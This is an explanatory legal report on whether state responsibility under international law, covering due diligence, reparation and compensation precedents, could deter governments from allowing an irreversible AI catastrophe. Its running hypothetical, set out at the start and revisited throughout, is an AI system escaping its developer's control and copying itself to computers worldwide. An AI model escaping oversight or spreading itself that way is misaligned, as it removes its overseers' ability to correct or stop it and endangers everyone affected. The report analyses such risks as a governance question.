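# Whether after-the-fact state responsibility can deter irreversible AI catastrophe

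## The question and the legal terms it turns on

State responsibility is the part of international law that governs what follows when a state breaks an obligation. The state must end any ongoing breach and repair the injury. Courts have applied these rules in cases involving mined waters and seized embassies. Lawyers now ask whether the rules could also achieve the harder goal of making governments prevent an irreversible disaster from artificial intelligence (AI).

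This report asks whether the prospect of being held responsible after an AI catastrophe would change what a state does beforehand. Suppose a company in state A is training a powerful AI system and loses control of it. Copies of the system spread to computers around the world and start doing damage. If existing duties of care extend to AI, A already had to make reasonable efforts before the escape to keep activities on its soil from seriously harming other countries. Its neighbours could have asked then whether any official knew what the company was building, whether A required safety tests, and whether anyone checked the results. A year later, they could demand that A end its breach and make reparation, which means restoring what they lost, paying for it, or at least acknowledging the wrong. A would reply that it had taken all the care anyone could reasonably expect. Even if A lost that argument,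 the copies would still be running and the deaths could not be undone.

### Primary and secondary rules

Lawyers distinguish primary rules, which set out what a state must do, such as protecting foreign embassies, from secondary rules, which set out what follows if the state fails. The main statement of the secondary rules is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), or the Articles on State Responsibility, by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. States never turned the text into a treaty, but courts and scholars largely accept it as custom, meaning law that grows out of what states generally do and regard as binding. Roberto Ago, the Italian lawyer who gave the project its structure, insisted on keeping the two kinds of rule apart, so the Articles don't define the content of any primary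 rule and would apply in the same way to a broken fishing treaty and an escaped AI.

Under Article 2, a state is responsible for an act or omission that is attributable to it and breaches an obligation binding on it at the time. The Commission found no general requirement of damage or intention, although some primary rules require one or the other. It gives the example of a treaty under which states promise to pass a uniform law. A state that never passes the law is in breach even if no other party can point to a loss.

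That example matters for AI because "after the fact" can mean after the breach or after the catastrophe, which may be years apart. If A's failure to supervise the company is already a breach, then A is responsible while the system is still in its data centre, and other states can complain while doing so might still help prevent the catastrophe. Whether a failure to prevent harm counts as a breach before the harm occurs depends on how one reads the primary rule.

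The primary rule in A's case is the duty of prevention, which requires a state to act to prevent significant harm to others from activities under its jurisdiction or control. The standard is due diligence, which demands reasonable efforts but does not require success. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, repeated this in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, holding that a state cannot be obliged to succeed in all circumstances but must use all the means reasonably available to it. A government that did everything reasonable could therefore owe nothing even if the system escaped.

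### Why a state answers for its own failure

International law does not treat private conduct, such as the company's, as the state's own merely because it happens on the state's territory or a national carries it out. The International Law Commission justifies this rule on the grounds that it limits responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and respects the autonomy of people who act on their own account. A is responsible for its own omission. Varga (2020), in *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government*, likewise holds the state responsible for failing to prevent or redress the conduct, not for the conduct itself.

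The principle is about a century old. In 1923 assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the border between Greece and Albania. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take reasonable measures to prevent it and pursue the criminal. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the 1979 seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran, holding Iran responsible because its authorities failed to take steps that the situation plainly called for.

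A case involving an industrial firm is a closer parallel to one involving an AI company. In 1986, pollution from the Swiss firm Sandoz poured into the Rhine. The Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical companies, according to the International Law Commission's (2001) separate articles on preventing transboundary harm.

This limits what A has at stake. A risks a finding against it only if it fails to supervise its AI companies reasonably, not whenever they cause harm. Its defence will be a record of licences, inspections and warnings. That gives A a reason to supervise well, but also a reason to keep a good record, which it could do without supervising well. However, the Articles treat a company's conduct as A's own if A's government directs or controls the work, for example through a military programme, or if the company exercises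 governmental powers that A has given it.

### Where the duty comes from

In 1928 the Swiss arbitrator Max Huber ruled that the Netherlands, not the United States, owned Palmas, a small island south of the Philippines. He reasoned that sovereignty gives a state exclusive authority over its territory and therefore obliges it to protect the rights of other states there. If only state A may police its territory, other states have to rely on A to do it. This includes policing data centres, which foreign inspectors cannot enter without A's permission. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, treats the Palmas award as the decision that made due diligence a corollary of sovereignty.

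The International Court of Justice applied this idea in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it knew, or must have known, that they were there and gave no warning. The Court refused to presume this knowledge merely because the mines lay in Albanian waters. It declared that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. UNIDIR draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action on its part must have had a real chance of preventing or reducing it.

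Mines are a familiar danger in a fixed place, but A's officials may know only that a company is building an AI system whose abilities nobody has fully measured, and that experts disagree about what it might do. Much of the legal argument about AI will probably concern the difference between these two kinds of knowledge.

The scope of the duty is also unsettled. In the climate proceedings, some participants told the International Court of Justice that it covered only direct harm across a border. The Court disagreed in its 2025 opinion and applied the duty to the climate as a whole, though that is still environmental harm. According to the International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2025), the Commission took up due diligence as a topic that year and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026),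 Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, complained that courts and states conflate several concepts. Oyarzábal suggested treating the rule against harming other states as the broad foundation, prevention as the more detailed version of that rule for environmental harm, and due diligence as the standard for judging compliance. The statement left open whether due diligence applies beyond environmental harm and whether it depends on territory. An AI that spreads by network from one country to all the others raises both questions.

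### Three outcomes

"Irreversible AI catastrophe" covers events that would differ greatly in legal terms. One is vast harm that leaves survivors and a working legal order. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. Even after a loss like that, there might be governments to bring and answer claims, and a court to hear them.

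An AI that nobody can contain is a different problem because the harm is ongoing. A may be no better able to stop it than anyone else. Ordering A to recall the system would be useless, and any estimate of the damage would be out of date by the time a judge read it. But states would still exist, and they would still have reasons to cooperate or to blame each other.

Extinction would leave no one to bring a claim, no court to hear it and no responsible state to answer it. Rhodes and Kemp define existential risk more broadly, to include any drastic and permanent curtailment of society's progress, with global collapse as a possible lower bound. A collapse that spared some people but destroyed their governments would have nearly the same legal effect as extinction, because nobody could bring or answer a claim.

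An argument that works for one of these outcomes can fail for another. The prospect of paying compensation might deter a government that expects to survive, but it cannot deter a government from risking a catastrophe that would leave nobody to claim compensation.

Experts disagree about how likely such outcomes are. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) finds no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction, but it cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a disaster this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Governments differ too. Britain's then deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while the rules reviewed in the paper, from Washington, Brussels and elsewhere, covered matters such as fraud and privacy but not extinction.

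### The sceptic and the reply

In *International Law for a Fragile World* (April 2026), Sayapin makes the sceptic's case about AI, arguing that "legality that activates only after breach arrives too late." International law, he argues, developed around identifiable actors whose decisions can be traced, but harm from AI arises from systems of code, data, commercial incentives and connected infrastructure spread over many countries. Legal responsibility remains, but control over the outcome weakens. Working out who was to blame takes time, and by then the damage may have spread through every connected system.

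A stronger sceptic would say that a duty gets its force from what happens to those who break it. If nothing can happen to A after the worst outcome, A has a duty in name only. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), describing a report on extreme AI risks, also relays the concern that the consequences may be too irreversible for anyone to learn from failure. That would be a problem for a legal system that improves case by case, because it relies on learning from earlier cases.

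The reply concedes part of this, since the International Law Commission itself preferred prevention to repair on the ground that compensation often cannot restore the situation before the accident. But on this view, the sceptic overlooks that the duty of prevention binds A the day before. The duty covers a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm, and it includes a continuing obligation to find out which activities carry such risks. Druzin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on different grounds. They argue that states must already regulate the risk of extinction from AI because of the human right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. They concede that the exact legal content of that principle remains in dispute.

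Sayapin's position is closer to this reply than his verdict suggests, because he would turn due diligence into continuous, anticipatory risk management, with compulsory assessments before anyone deploys high-impact AI. Some of that is already in the Commission's 2001 text. But the text applies only to activities that risk causing harm through their physical consequences, and the Commission added that the harm must result from the physical quality of the activity. It is far from obvious that software meets that test.

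The rest of the reply is the claim that the duty affects what governments do even if nobody ever faces consequences for breaking it. No legal text can establish this, because a rule can legally bind a government that ignores it.

### Deterrence and guidance

A rule can affect conduct through deterrence or guidance, which people often confuse. Deterrence depends on A's government comparing what it would gain by leaving the company alone (faster development, tax revenue, a contented industry) with the amount it might have to pay later, multiplied by the chance of having to pay. Guidance does not require this calculation. For example, an official drafting licence conditions can ask the ministry's lawyer what A's obligations require and write the answer into the licence without estimating anyone's chance of winning a lawsuit.

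An old dispute among jurists is closely related to this distinction. Hans Kelsen thought of law as a coercive order. For him, the main consequence of a wrong was that the injured state might apply a sanction, which the wrongdoer could avoid by making reparation. Dionisio Anzilotti thought the main consequence was the reparation that one state owes another. According to the International Law Commission, the view that prevailed does not limit the consequences to either one. The dispute was about the legal consequences of a breach, so a lawyer can reject Kelsen's theory and still believe that governments respond mainly to threats. But Kelsen's theory makes it easy to assume that a duty without a sanction is no duty at all, and the harder sceptic assumes something very similar.

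Public blame costs no money, but it can still act as a threat rather than as guidance, as when a minister tightens supervision for fear of condemnation at the United Nations. Its advantage over compensation is that it can come early. Other states can condemn lax supervision while the system is still in its data centre.

A legal rule can still guide a state's conduct when there is no sanction to deter it. If the feared outcome is extinction, nobody will be left to claim compensation, so the threat of later payment gives A no added reason to prevent it. Any effect that state responsibility still has on A must come beforehand, either through officials who follow the rule because it is the law or through pressure over a breach that has not yet killed anyone. A could impose the same licence condition out of respect for the law, fear of blame or a wish to survive, and the public record of what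 a government did will seldom show which motive led it to act.

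## What a state owes after a catastrophe

Suppose a court finds that state A broke the law by failing to supervise its AI company with reasonable care. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, A must end the breach and make reparation. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that these duties arise automatically, whether or not another state protests. Their practical value depends on who and what survives the catastrophe.

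### Ending the breach

Under Article 30, A must stop a wrongful act that is still going on and, if circumstances require, give assurances or guarantees that it will not happen again. The rule covers omissions, so a government that has never inspected its AI companies must start inspecting them. A cannot argue that the burden of stopping would be out of proportion to the benefit, although that argument can sometimes defeat a claim for restitution.

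If governments survive the catastrophe, Article 30 remains mostly useful. Other companies in A may be building similar systems, and A's neighbours could ask for a licensing law or regular inspections as a guarantee. The Trail Smelter arbitration is an old precedent. Sulphur dioxide from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in the United States, and the tribunal awarded compensation and specified measures the smelter had to adopt to prevent further damage. But courts often leave the details to the wrongdoer. In the LaGrand case, the United States admitted failing to tell two German prisoners of their right to consular help. The International Court of Justice accepted its commitment to better procedures as a sufficient general assurance, and let it choose the means of remedy if it failed again. A might likewise satisfy a court with a programme of its own design.

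If nobody can contain an AI, a state can end its breach without ending the harm. State A's breach was its failure to take care, which it can remedy by closing the laboratory and searching its data centres. But copies of the AI in other countries would keep running, and those countries would by then have their own duty to deal with them. A could comply fully with Article 30 while the damage kept growing, and after extinction A would no longer exist to comply. The rule is probably most useful after a smaller accident, when a guarantee of better supervision could still prevent a larger one.

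### Restoring what was lost

Article 31 requires full reparation. The standard comes from a 1928 judgment about a German-owned factory at Chorzów that Poland had seized. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that a wrongdoer should, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" and put the victim in the position it would probably have been in had the act not occurred.

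A would have to repair only the injury that its breach caused. The International Court of Justice requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the injury, and A would probably contest this link hardest. A would not owe less merely because it could also blame the company or a thief who copied the system. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court held Albania liable for all the damage to the British ships, although another state appears to have laid the mines. The International Law Commission concludes that a responsible state must repair the whole injury unless it can show that a distinct part of it had another cause. A could, however, ask to pay less if a neighbour had made its own losses worse by failing to take reasonable precautions once the system was loose.

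A's better argument is that supervision would have made no difference. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded no money because the evidence did not show with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the killings by fulfilling that duty. Experts who disagree about how an AI system escaped will disagree even more about whether an inspector would have caught the problem. In 2022, however, the Court reversed the burden of proof for injuries in Ituri, a district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo that Ugandan forces had occupied. Uganda had to prove that its failures had not caused a particular injury there. A also controls its own territory, but the Court based the reversal on Uganda's position as an occupying power.

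Restitution comes first among the forms of reparation. Article 35 requires a state to re-establish the situation that existed before the wrong. Material impossibility excuses a state from doing so, but political or administrative difficulty does not. A could return stolen data, but it could not bring back the dead or recall an AI that nobody can contain. It would still owe whatever restitution remained possible, such as removing the copies within its reach, and compensation for the damage that restitution could not repair.

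### Putting a price on the loss

Compensation under Article 36 covers "any financially assessable damage", including lost profits if the claimant can establish them. The International Law Commission includes grief and suffering, as well as environmental damage that is hard to price. If a catastrophe left survivors, compensation would in principle cover most of what it destroyed.

The method tribunals have used to value deaths fails when no one survives to claim. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in 1915, the umpire of a German-American claims commission set out a formula that later tribunals often followed. It adds up what the dead person would probably have contributed to the claimant, the value of that person's care or services, and a reasonable sum for the claimant's own mental suffering. All three are losses to someone who is still alive, so fewer people can claim when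 a whole family dies together. If everyone dies, the total is zero, although the harm could not be greater.

Tribunals have also dealt with far smaller sums than an AI catastrophe would involve. In 1949 the International Court of Justice awarded Britain £843,947 for the Corfu Channel explosions. It made no other award of compensation in the twentieth century, according to the proposal that led the Commission to take up the subject, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (Paparinskis, 2024). The Court has made larger awards since, but has also cut claims heavily.

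In 2018 the Court ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica $378,890.59 for clearing trees and digging channels in a protected wetland. Costa Rica had asked for about $6.7 million. Less than a third of the award was for damage to the wetland itself, and most of the rest reimbursed Costa Rica for expenses such as monitoring the site.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo claimed more than $11 billion from Uganda over the war that began there in 1998. In 2022 the International Court of Justice awarded it $325 million, less than 3 per cent of its claim. The award comprised $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. The Court used rough overall sums because the evidence did not allow precise ones. It rejected a claim of more than $5 billion for damage to the Congolese economy as a whole because it found no sufficiently direct and certain link to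 Uganda's conduct. This precedent is discouraging for any state whose economy collapses after an AI disaster elsewhere.

The largest modern example came from the UN Security Council rather than a court. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council declared Iraq liable for any direct loss, including environmental damage, and set up the UN Compensation Commission to process the claims. Claimants sought about $352.5 billion. The commission awarded about $52.4 billion, which Iraq took until January 2022 to pay. The money came from Iraq's oil revenue, under an arrangement the Council imposed after Iraq had lost the war. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, can each veto a similar resolution against themselves.

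States sometimes agree on compensation without a tribunal. Iraq paid the United States $27 million for the 37 deaths caused by an air attack on the warship *Stark* in 1987, or about $730,000 per death. Rhodes and Kemp's threshold for a global catastrophe is roughly 800 million deaths. At the *Stark* rate, without adjusting for inflation, compensation for that many deaths would be about $584 trillion, around five times the world's annual economic output, excluding property damage.

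Even so, governments still invoke full reparation as the standard. The UK Government's *Convention Establishing International Claims Commission Ukraine* (2026) contains a treaty on claims arising from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty's preamble cites both the Articles and the responsible state's obligation to make full reparation.

### No punishment, and perhaps no ruin

The general law of state responsibility has no equivalent of punitive damages, which a domestic court can sometimes order a reckless company to pay on top of compensation for the harm it caused. The International Law Commission says that compensation is not meant to punish the wrongdoer or make an example of it, and cites a 1989 decision in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that international law did not recognise punitive damages. A government that recklessly risked a global catastrophe would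 therefore owe the same as one that had been moderately careless, if the harm was the same. It would owe nothing extra for the years in which it took the same risk and no harm resulted.

Even compensation limited to the actual loss could ruin a country. In a 1996 draft, the Commission barred reparation that would deprive a population of its own means of subsistence, but it left this rule out of the final Articles. It answered the worry about crippling demands by pointing to limits within each form of reparation. Restitution must not impose a burden out of all proportion to its benefit, compensation excludes remote damage, and satisfaction must not be out of proportion to the injury. But these limits depend on the injury, not on what the responsible state can afford. After an AI catastrophe, the injury would be so great that a ruinous bill could still be proportionate. The International Court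 of Justice avoided the problem in the Congo's case against Uganda by finding that Uganda could pay.

The argument for capping what A owes is that its people would pay, some of them for decades, for decisions that few of them made, and many would be victims of the same disaster. But its neighbours' people must bear any loss that A doesn't pay for, and they had even less say in what A's company did. A rule that protected basic subsistence would be easier to defend than one that let a rich state stop paying when payment became inconvenient. Either rule would reduce whatever deterrent effect the prospect of payment has.

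In *Climate Change Reparations and the Law and Practice of State Responsibility* (2017), the legal scholar Benoit Mayer gives a different reason for accepting less than full payment. Mayer doubts that states' practice supports full reparation for injuries on the scale of climate change, and argues for partial reparation that encourages polluting states to change their conduct. This makes sense for emissions, because a payment this year can influence what a government does next year. It could also work after a limited AI disaster, if A still had an industry to regulate, but it would be much less useful if a single event did all the damage.

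### Apologies and inquiries

Article 37 provides for satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement, an expression of regret or an apology, where restitution and compensation cannot make good the injury. The International Law Commission had in mind affronts to the state itself, such as an insult to its flag or a violation of its territory, rather than all losses that money cannot measure. Its examples are mostly diplomatic. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbour, France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island, then broke the agreement. A tribunal declared that France had acted wrongfully, ordered no compensation, and recommended that France put $2 million into a friendship fund.

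An apology would be a feeble remedy for millions of deaths, though some survivors might want one. An inquiry would be worth more. The Commission lists an investigation into the causes of an accident as a possible form of satisfaction, along with disciplinary or criminal proceedings against the people responsible. If an AI were still spreading, its developer's training records and internal warnings might help engineers in other countries limit it. Satisfaction must not humiliate the responsible state, but a request for those records seems unlikely to do so.

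### Who may claim

Critics of state responsibility sometimes call it a bilateral system, in which one state injures another and then makes reparation. The older cases fit that description, and so does much of Article 42, which defines an injured state. A state counts as injured if the responsible state owed the obligation to it individually. If the obligation was owed to a group of states or to all states, a state must usually show that the breach specially affected it compared with the others. For example, if a state pollutes the high seas, coastal states whose beaches are covered in toxic waste meet that test.

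If an AI catastrophe harmed every country about equally, no country would meet the test as literally worded, because none would stand out from the others. States would have to argue that A owed each of them individually a duty not to harm them, which is plausible for damage to a neighbour but less certain for a worldwide danger. A treaty could remove the problem, because Article 42 also treats every party as injured by a breach that radically changes the position of all the others, as a serious breach of a disarmament treaty would. If states agreed to limits on AI development that each accepted only because the others did, a major violation could count as an injury to all the others even before any system escaped.

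Article 48 is the main reply to the criticism that state responsibility is bilateral. It allows any state to invoke responsibility for breach of an obligation owed to all states, and members of a group of states to do so for breach of an obligation that protects their collective interest. The International Law Commission wrote it as a deliberate departure from a 1966 judgment in which the International Court of Justice dismissed Ethiopia and Liberia's challenge to South Africa's rule over South West Africa, now Namibia. The article could apply to AI if the duty of prevention is owed to all states. The Court found in 2025 that the duty to protect the climate is owed to all states.

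The International Court of Justice has since applied this idea, letting states sue over breaches that did not specially affect them. Belgium sued Senegal for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, who was living in Dakar and was accused of torture. In 2012 the Court held that any party to the UN Convention against Torture could demand that another party stop breaching it, without showing a special interest. It ordered Senegal to submit the case to its prosecutors without further delay unless it extradited Habré. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, Myanmar objected that The Gambia, a West African country, was not specially affected by the alleged genocide of the Rohingya. The Court rejected the objection in 2022 and let the case proceed under the Genocide Convention.

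These cases largely answer the criticism, but both were brought under treaties that also gave the Court jurisdiction. A state complaining about AI might have only customary law to rely on and no court able to hear its claim. It could still protest, which the Commission notes generally requires no special legal interest.

A state that was not injured can demand an end to the breach and, where appropriate, guarantees against repetition. It can also ask the responsible state to make reparation to the injured state or to the people whom the obligation protects. It cannot claim compensation for itself or demand anything that the injured state could not have demanded, so if restitution to the victim is impossible, no other state can demand it either. The International Law Commission acknowledged that the right to seek reparation for others involved some development of the law, and that the Articles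 could not resolve every question about who can represent a victim that is not a state.

That right could matter if a catastrophe destroyed some governments and spared others, because a surviving state might press a claim for people who no longer had a government. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (Oyarzábal, 2026) lists two open questions about how far the right goes: whether an uninjured state may seek compensation on behalf of an injured one, and whether compensation remains available when another state has already complained but asked only for the breach to stop. On 30 July 2026, the International Law Commission (2026) added the topic of obligations owed to all states to its programme and appointed Masahiko Asada to lead the work.

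### Two attempts to improve compensation

The International Law Commission is also revisiting compensation. Shao, in *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing*, calls the general rules "strikingly thin and abstract", and Article 36 has only two sentences. The Commission took up the topic in 2025 under Mārtiņš Paparinskis, whose first report is dated 10 March 2026. The Commission says members debated it from 7 to 14 July, and the work is still at an early stage.

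One proposal in the report is a safeguard against crippling compensation. Oyarzábal supports it, partly because the fear of huge awards to foreign investors may discourage governments from regulating in the public interest. In the case of AI, a ceiling on compensation would protect A if its safety rules led foreign investors to sue, but also if it had written no safety rules and a disaster followed.

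Members also disagree about how general the new rules should be. Paparinskis started from the view that a breach has the same consequences whatever kind of obligation is breached, unless a special rule applies. Oyarzábal thinks that compensation should depend on the obligation, and that causation cannot be separated from it either. Oyarzábal's approach would probably suit AI better, because a rule written for failures of prevention could settle who must prove that proper supervision would have made a difference, the point on which the claim over Srebrenica failed.

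A loss too large for a state to pay would remain so under either approach. The project also excludes compensation for harm from conduct that international law does not prohibit, so it would not help the victims of an escape that happened despite reasonable care.

A compensation fund could fill that gap because it can pay without proof of fault. Tran (2026) examines this possibility in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* by comparing AI with vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. Tran identifies several features that an international scheme might borrow, including strict liability (liability without fault) and pools that many parties pay into. The paper does not propose a particular institution, because Tran sees large political and economic obstacles to any binding agreement while states are competing over AI.

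A pool works well when many members pay in and only a few suffer a loss at any one time. Tran observes that insurers handle harms best when they can identify the victims and measure the damage, and that the state sometimes has to back insurers for nuclear accidents. Collective, long-running harms such as climate change already exceed what insurance markets can absorb. A worldwide AI catastrophe would be even harder for a pool to cover, because every member would need to draw on it at once. The pool might pay for a serious accident in one region, but its money could not restore control of a system that had spread everywhere or compensate anyone after human extinction.

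Tran recognises that the most extreme and sudden cases call for something other than a fund. Tran suggests that such high stakes might push states towards shared safeguards or binding limits on risk for errors in AI-assisted nuclear command, or attacks on critical infrastructure. Those measures would have to be in place before the accident.

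## What the duty of prevention demands before any harm

Suppose the company in state A has just begun training its system and has caused no harm. Lawyers who reject the sceptic's view say that A already owes its neighbours reasonable care, and that A is already breaching that duty if its government does nothing. The first claim is well established for rivers and air pollution. It is less clear whether A has broken the law before any harm occurs, or whether the duty applies to AI at all.

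### When the duty begins

The International Court of Justice gave the clearest statement of when a duty to prevent begins in Bosnia v. Serbia (2007), a case about genocide. It held that a state must act once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The Court thought it would be absurd for the duty to begin only when the killing did, since its purpose was to prevent the killing. It also held that a state cannot excuse itself by showing that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. A state facing a claim over an AI catastrophe would probably argue that a rival country would have built the same system anyway, but the Court's reasoning makes that a weak defence.

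The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention break the duty into steps for hazardous activities. A must require a company to get permission before starting the activity, and must base its decision on an assessment of possible harm to other countries. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, A must notify the countries at risk, give them up to six months to reply before it decides, and consult them about safeguards. It must also keep them informed afterwards and prepare for emergencies. A could fail at any of these steps while the system was still in its data centre.

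The care a state must take depends on the danger, an idea almost as old as due diligence itself. Ridings (2024), in *La diligence due en droit international*, traces the concept to nineteenth-century rules on neutrality and on the protection of foreigners. In the best-known neutrality dispute, a private shipyard on the Mersey built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. The ship escaped in 1862, although American diplomats had told the British government what it was for. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal in Geneva found that Britain had failed to use due diligence. It said that a neutral government's care had to be in exact proportion to the risks the warring sides faced.

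Unlike Britain, A may have received no warnings, in which case it would be in breach only if it should have known of the danger. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to study this part of the test more closely. The test has long required the vigilance expected of a good government in looking for risks, and in Oyarzábal's view, the more technologically capable a state is, the more it should know. A rich country with its own AI testing institute would therefore have to know more than a poor country without one.

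Governments have an incentive not to test AI systems, because testing gathers evidence that others could later use against them, and a government that never tests can plead ignorance. The words "should have known" are meant to defeat that plea, but they work only if a court can say what a careful government would have found. That may be hard when a system's abilities surprise the people who built it.

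### The date of the breach

A duty to prevent harm can bind a state before the state has breached it. Under Article 14(3) of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event "when the event occurs". The International Court of Justice applied this rule in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, holding that a state could be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide took place.

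Applied to AI, this rule would let State A allow its company to train one dangerous system after another without inspection, and A would breach nothing as long as nothing went wrong. Its neighbours could remind it of its duty but could not yet accuse it of a breach. If a system then killed everyone, the breach would begin at about the time of the deaths, which would leave no one to complain. It would begin earlier if "the event" meant the system's escape rather than the deaths that followed, but no court has had to decide which counts.

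In 1978 Roberto Ago proposed a blunter rule to the International Law Commission, a separate Article 23 under which a state breached a duty to prevent an event only if the event followed from its failure to prevent it. In a later draft, the Commission deleted that article and put the present wording into an article on how long a breach lasts. It also deleted Articles 20 and 21, which had distinguished obligations that require particular conduct from those that require a result. The final text therefore sets the date of breach for any duty to prevent a given event, but it does not identify which duties are of that kind. A lawyer has to consult the primary rule to determine that.

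Lawyers who favour an earlier date argue that the duty to prevent transboundary harm governs a state's conduct, so a state breaches it by failing to act as required. Article 3 of the 2001 articles on prevention, which UNIDIR quotes, supports them. It requires a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm "or at any event to minimize the risk thereof", and a government can fail to minimise a risk even if no harm occurs. On this reading, A's breach would start when it should have acted and continue until it did, under the rule for continuing wrongs in Article 14(2).

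Oyarzábal gives another argument for the earlier date. Due diligence seems to aim at a result, but courts use it to judge conduct. Oyarzábal thinks this apparent paradox disappears once the primary rule sets out what a careful state must do, because doing those things is then the result the law requires. If the law obliged A to demand safety tests and A demanded none, A would already have fallen short.

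Both sides can cite Bosnia v. Serbia on whether a state can breach a duty of prevention before any harm occurs. The Court said that it was not laying down a rule for every duty to prevent, which leaves room for a different answer about dangerous technology. But it also described Article 14(3) as a general rule of state responsibility. The case concerned the duty to prevent genocide, and the Court could determine whether one had occurred at Srebrenica. A duty to keep a risk low is not tied to a single event of that kind, which is a good reason to treat it differently, though no court has yet clearly done so.

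### What courts have found without proof of harm

Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, distinguishes a backward-looking side of the duty of prevention, which is about repairing harm, from a forward-looking side, which is about stopping harm before it happens. The article is about solar radiation modification, a group of proposed ways to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. Like AI, this technology could affect many countries before any treaty specifically governs it.

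According to Sulyok, international courts have consistently enforced the backward-looking side of the duty of prevention, but they have never found a breach of the forward-looking side where there was no material harm. Sulyok maintains that the forward-looking side is still just as binding, and cites scholars who accept that a breach is possible before any environmental damage occurs.

One judgment comes close to being a counterexample. Costa Rica built a road about 160 kilometres long, much of it beside the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. Nicaragua complained that soil from the construction was washing into the river. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that the road accounted for at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment, and that Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The court still held that Costa Rica had broken international law by failing to assess the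 environmental impact before building.

Under the Court's reasoning, before an activity that could damage a neighbour's environment begins, the state must find out whether there is a risk of significant harm. If there is, it must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify the neighbour and consult it in good faith. Costa Rica pointed to studies it had made after work began, but the Court held that an assessment has to come first.

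This helps A's neighbours only partly. The Court treated the missing assessment separately from the duty to prevent harm itself, and it dismissed the claim that Costa Rica had breached that duty because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. Sulyok's statement therefore holds if it refers to the duty to prevent harm as a whole. But a state can clearly breach one part of that duty before anyone suffers. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) explains how this fits with the rest of the law: most duties of care require reasonable conduct, but some require a definite product, such as an impact assessment, which must exist when work begins.

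The Court's only remedy was a declaration that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully, which it considered sufficient. It ordered no compensation, because Nicaragua had proved no harm, and it did not require Costa Rica to restore the land, so the road stayed in place.

An earlier case about industry on a shared river ended similarly. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the River Uruguay, which forms its border with Argentina. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its treaty with Argentina by failing to inform the river's joint commission and to notify Argentina properly before authorising the mills. The Court found no breach of the duties to protect the river, and it let the one mill already running continue.

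*Pulp Mills* also established that general international law requires an impact assessment where an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. But the Court left each state to decide in its own law what the assessment must contain, taking into account the project's size and likely effects. If the same rule applied to AI, A could ask its company for a short report on electricity and cooling water and call it an assessment. A neighbour would then have to show that a careful government would also have asked whether the system could copy itself to other computers, which is much harder than proving that no report exists.

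### Harm that nobody can undo

In their dissent in *Pulp Mills*, Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma criticised the majority for weighing complicated scientific evidence without appointing its own experts. Sulyok quotes their argument that a court should reason in terms of prevention rather than compensation, especially when harm may be irreversible.

A dissent does not make law, but the majority of the Court had already accepted the underlying point in its 1997 judgment on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. It called for vigilance and prevention because environmental damage is often irreversible and reparation for such damage has limits. It is difficult to turn this observation into something a state must do by a certain date.

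Recent advisory opinions on climate change partly clarify what the duty of prevention demands. Le Moli (2026), in *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*, finds that the opinions of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (May 2024), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (July 2025) and the International Court of Justice (July 2025) share a legal core, which includes a stringent duty of due diligence under customary international law. These opinions do not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but in May 2026 the UN General Assembly called on all states to comply with the International Court of Justice's opinion.

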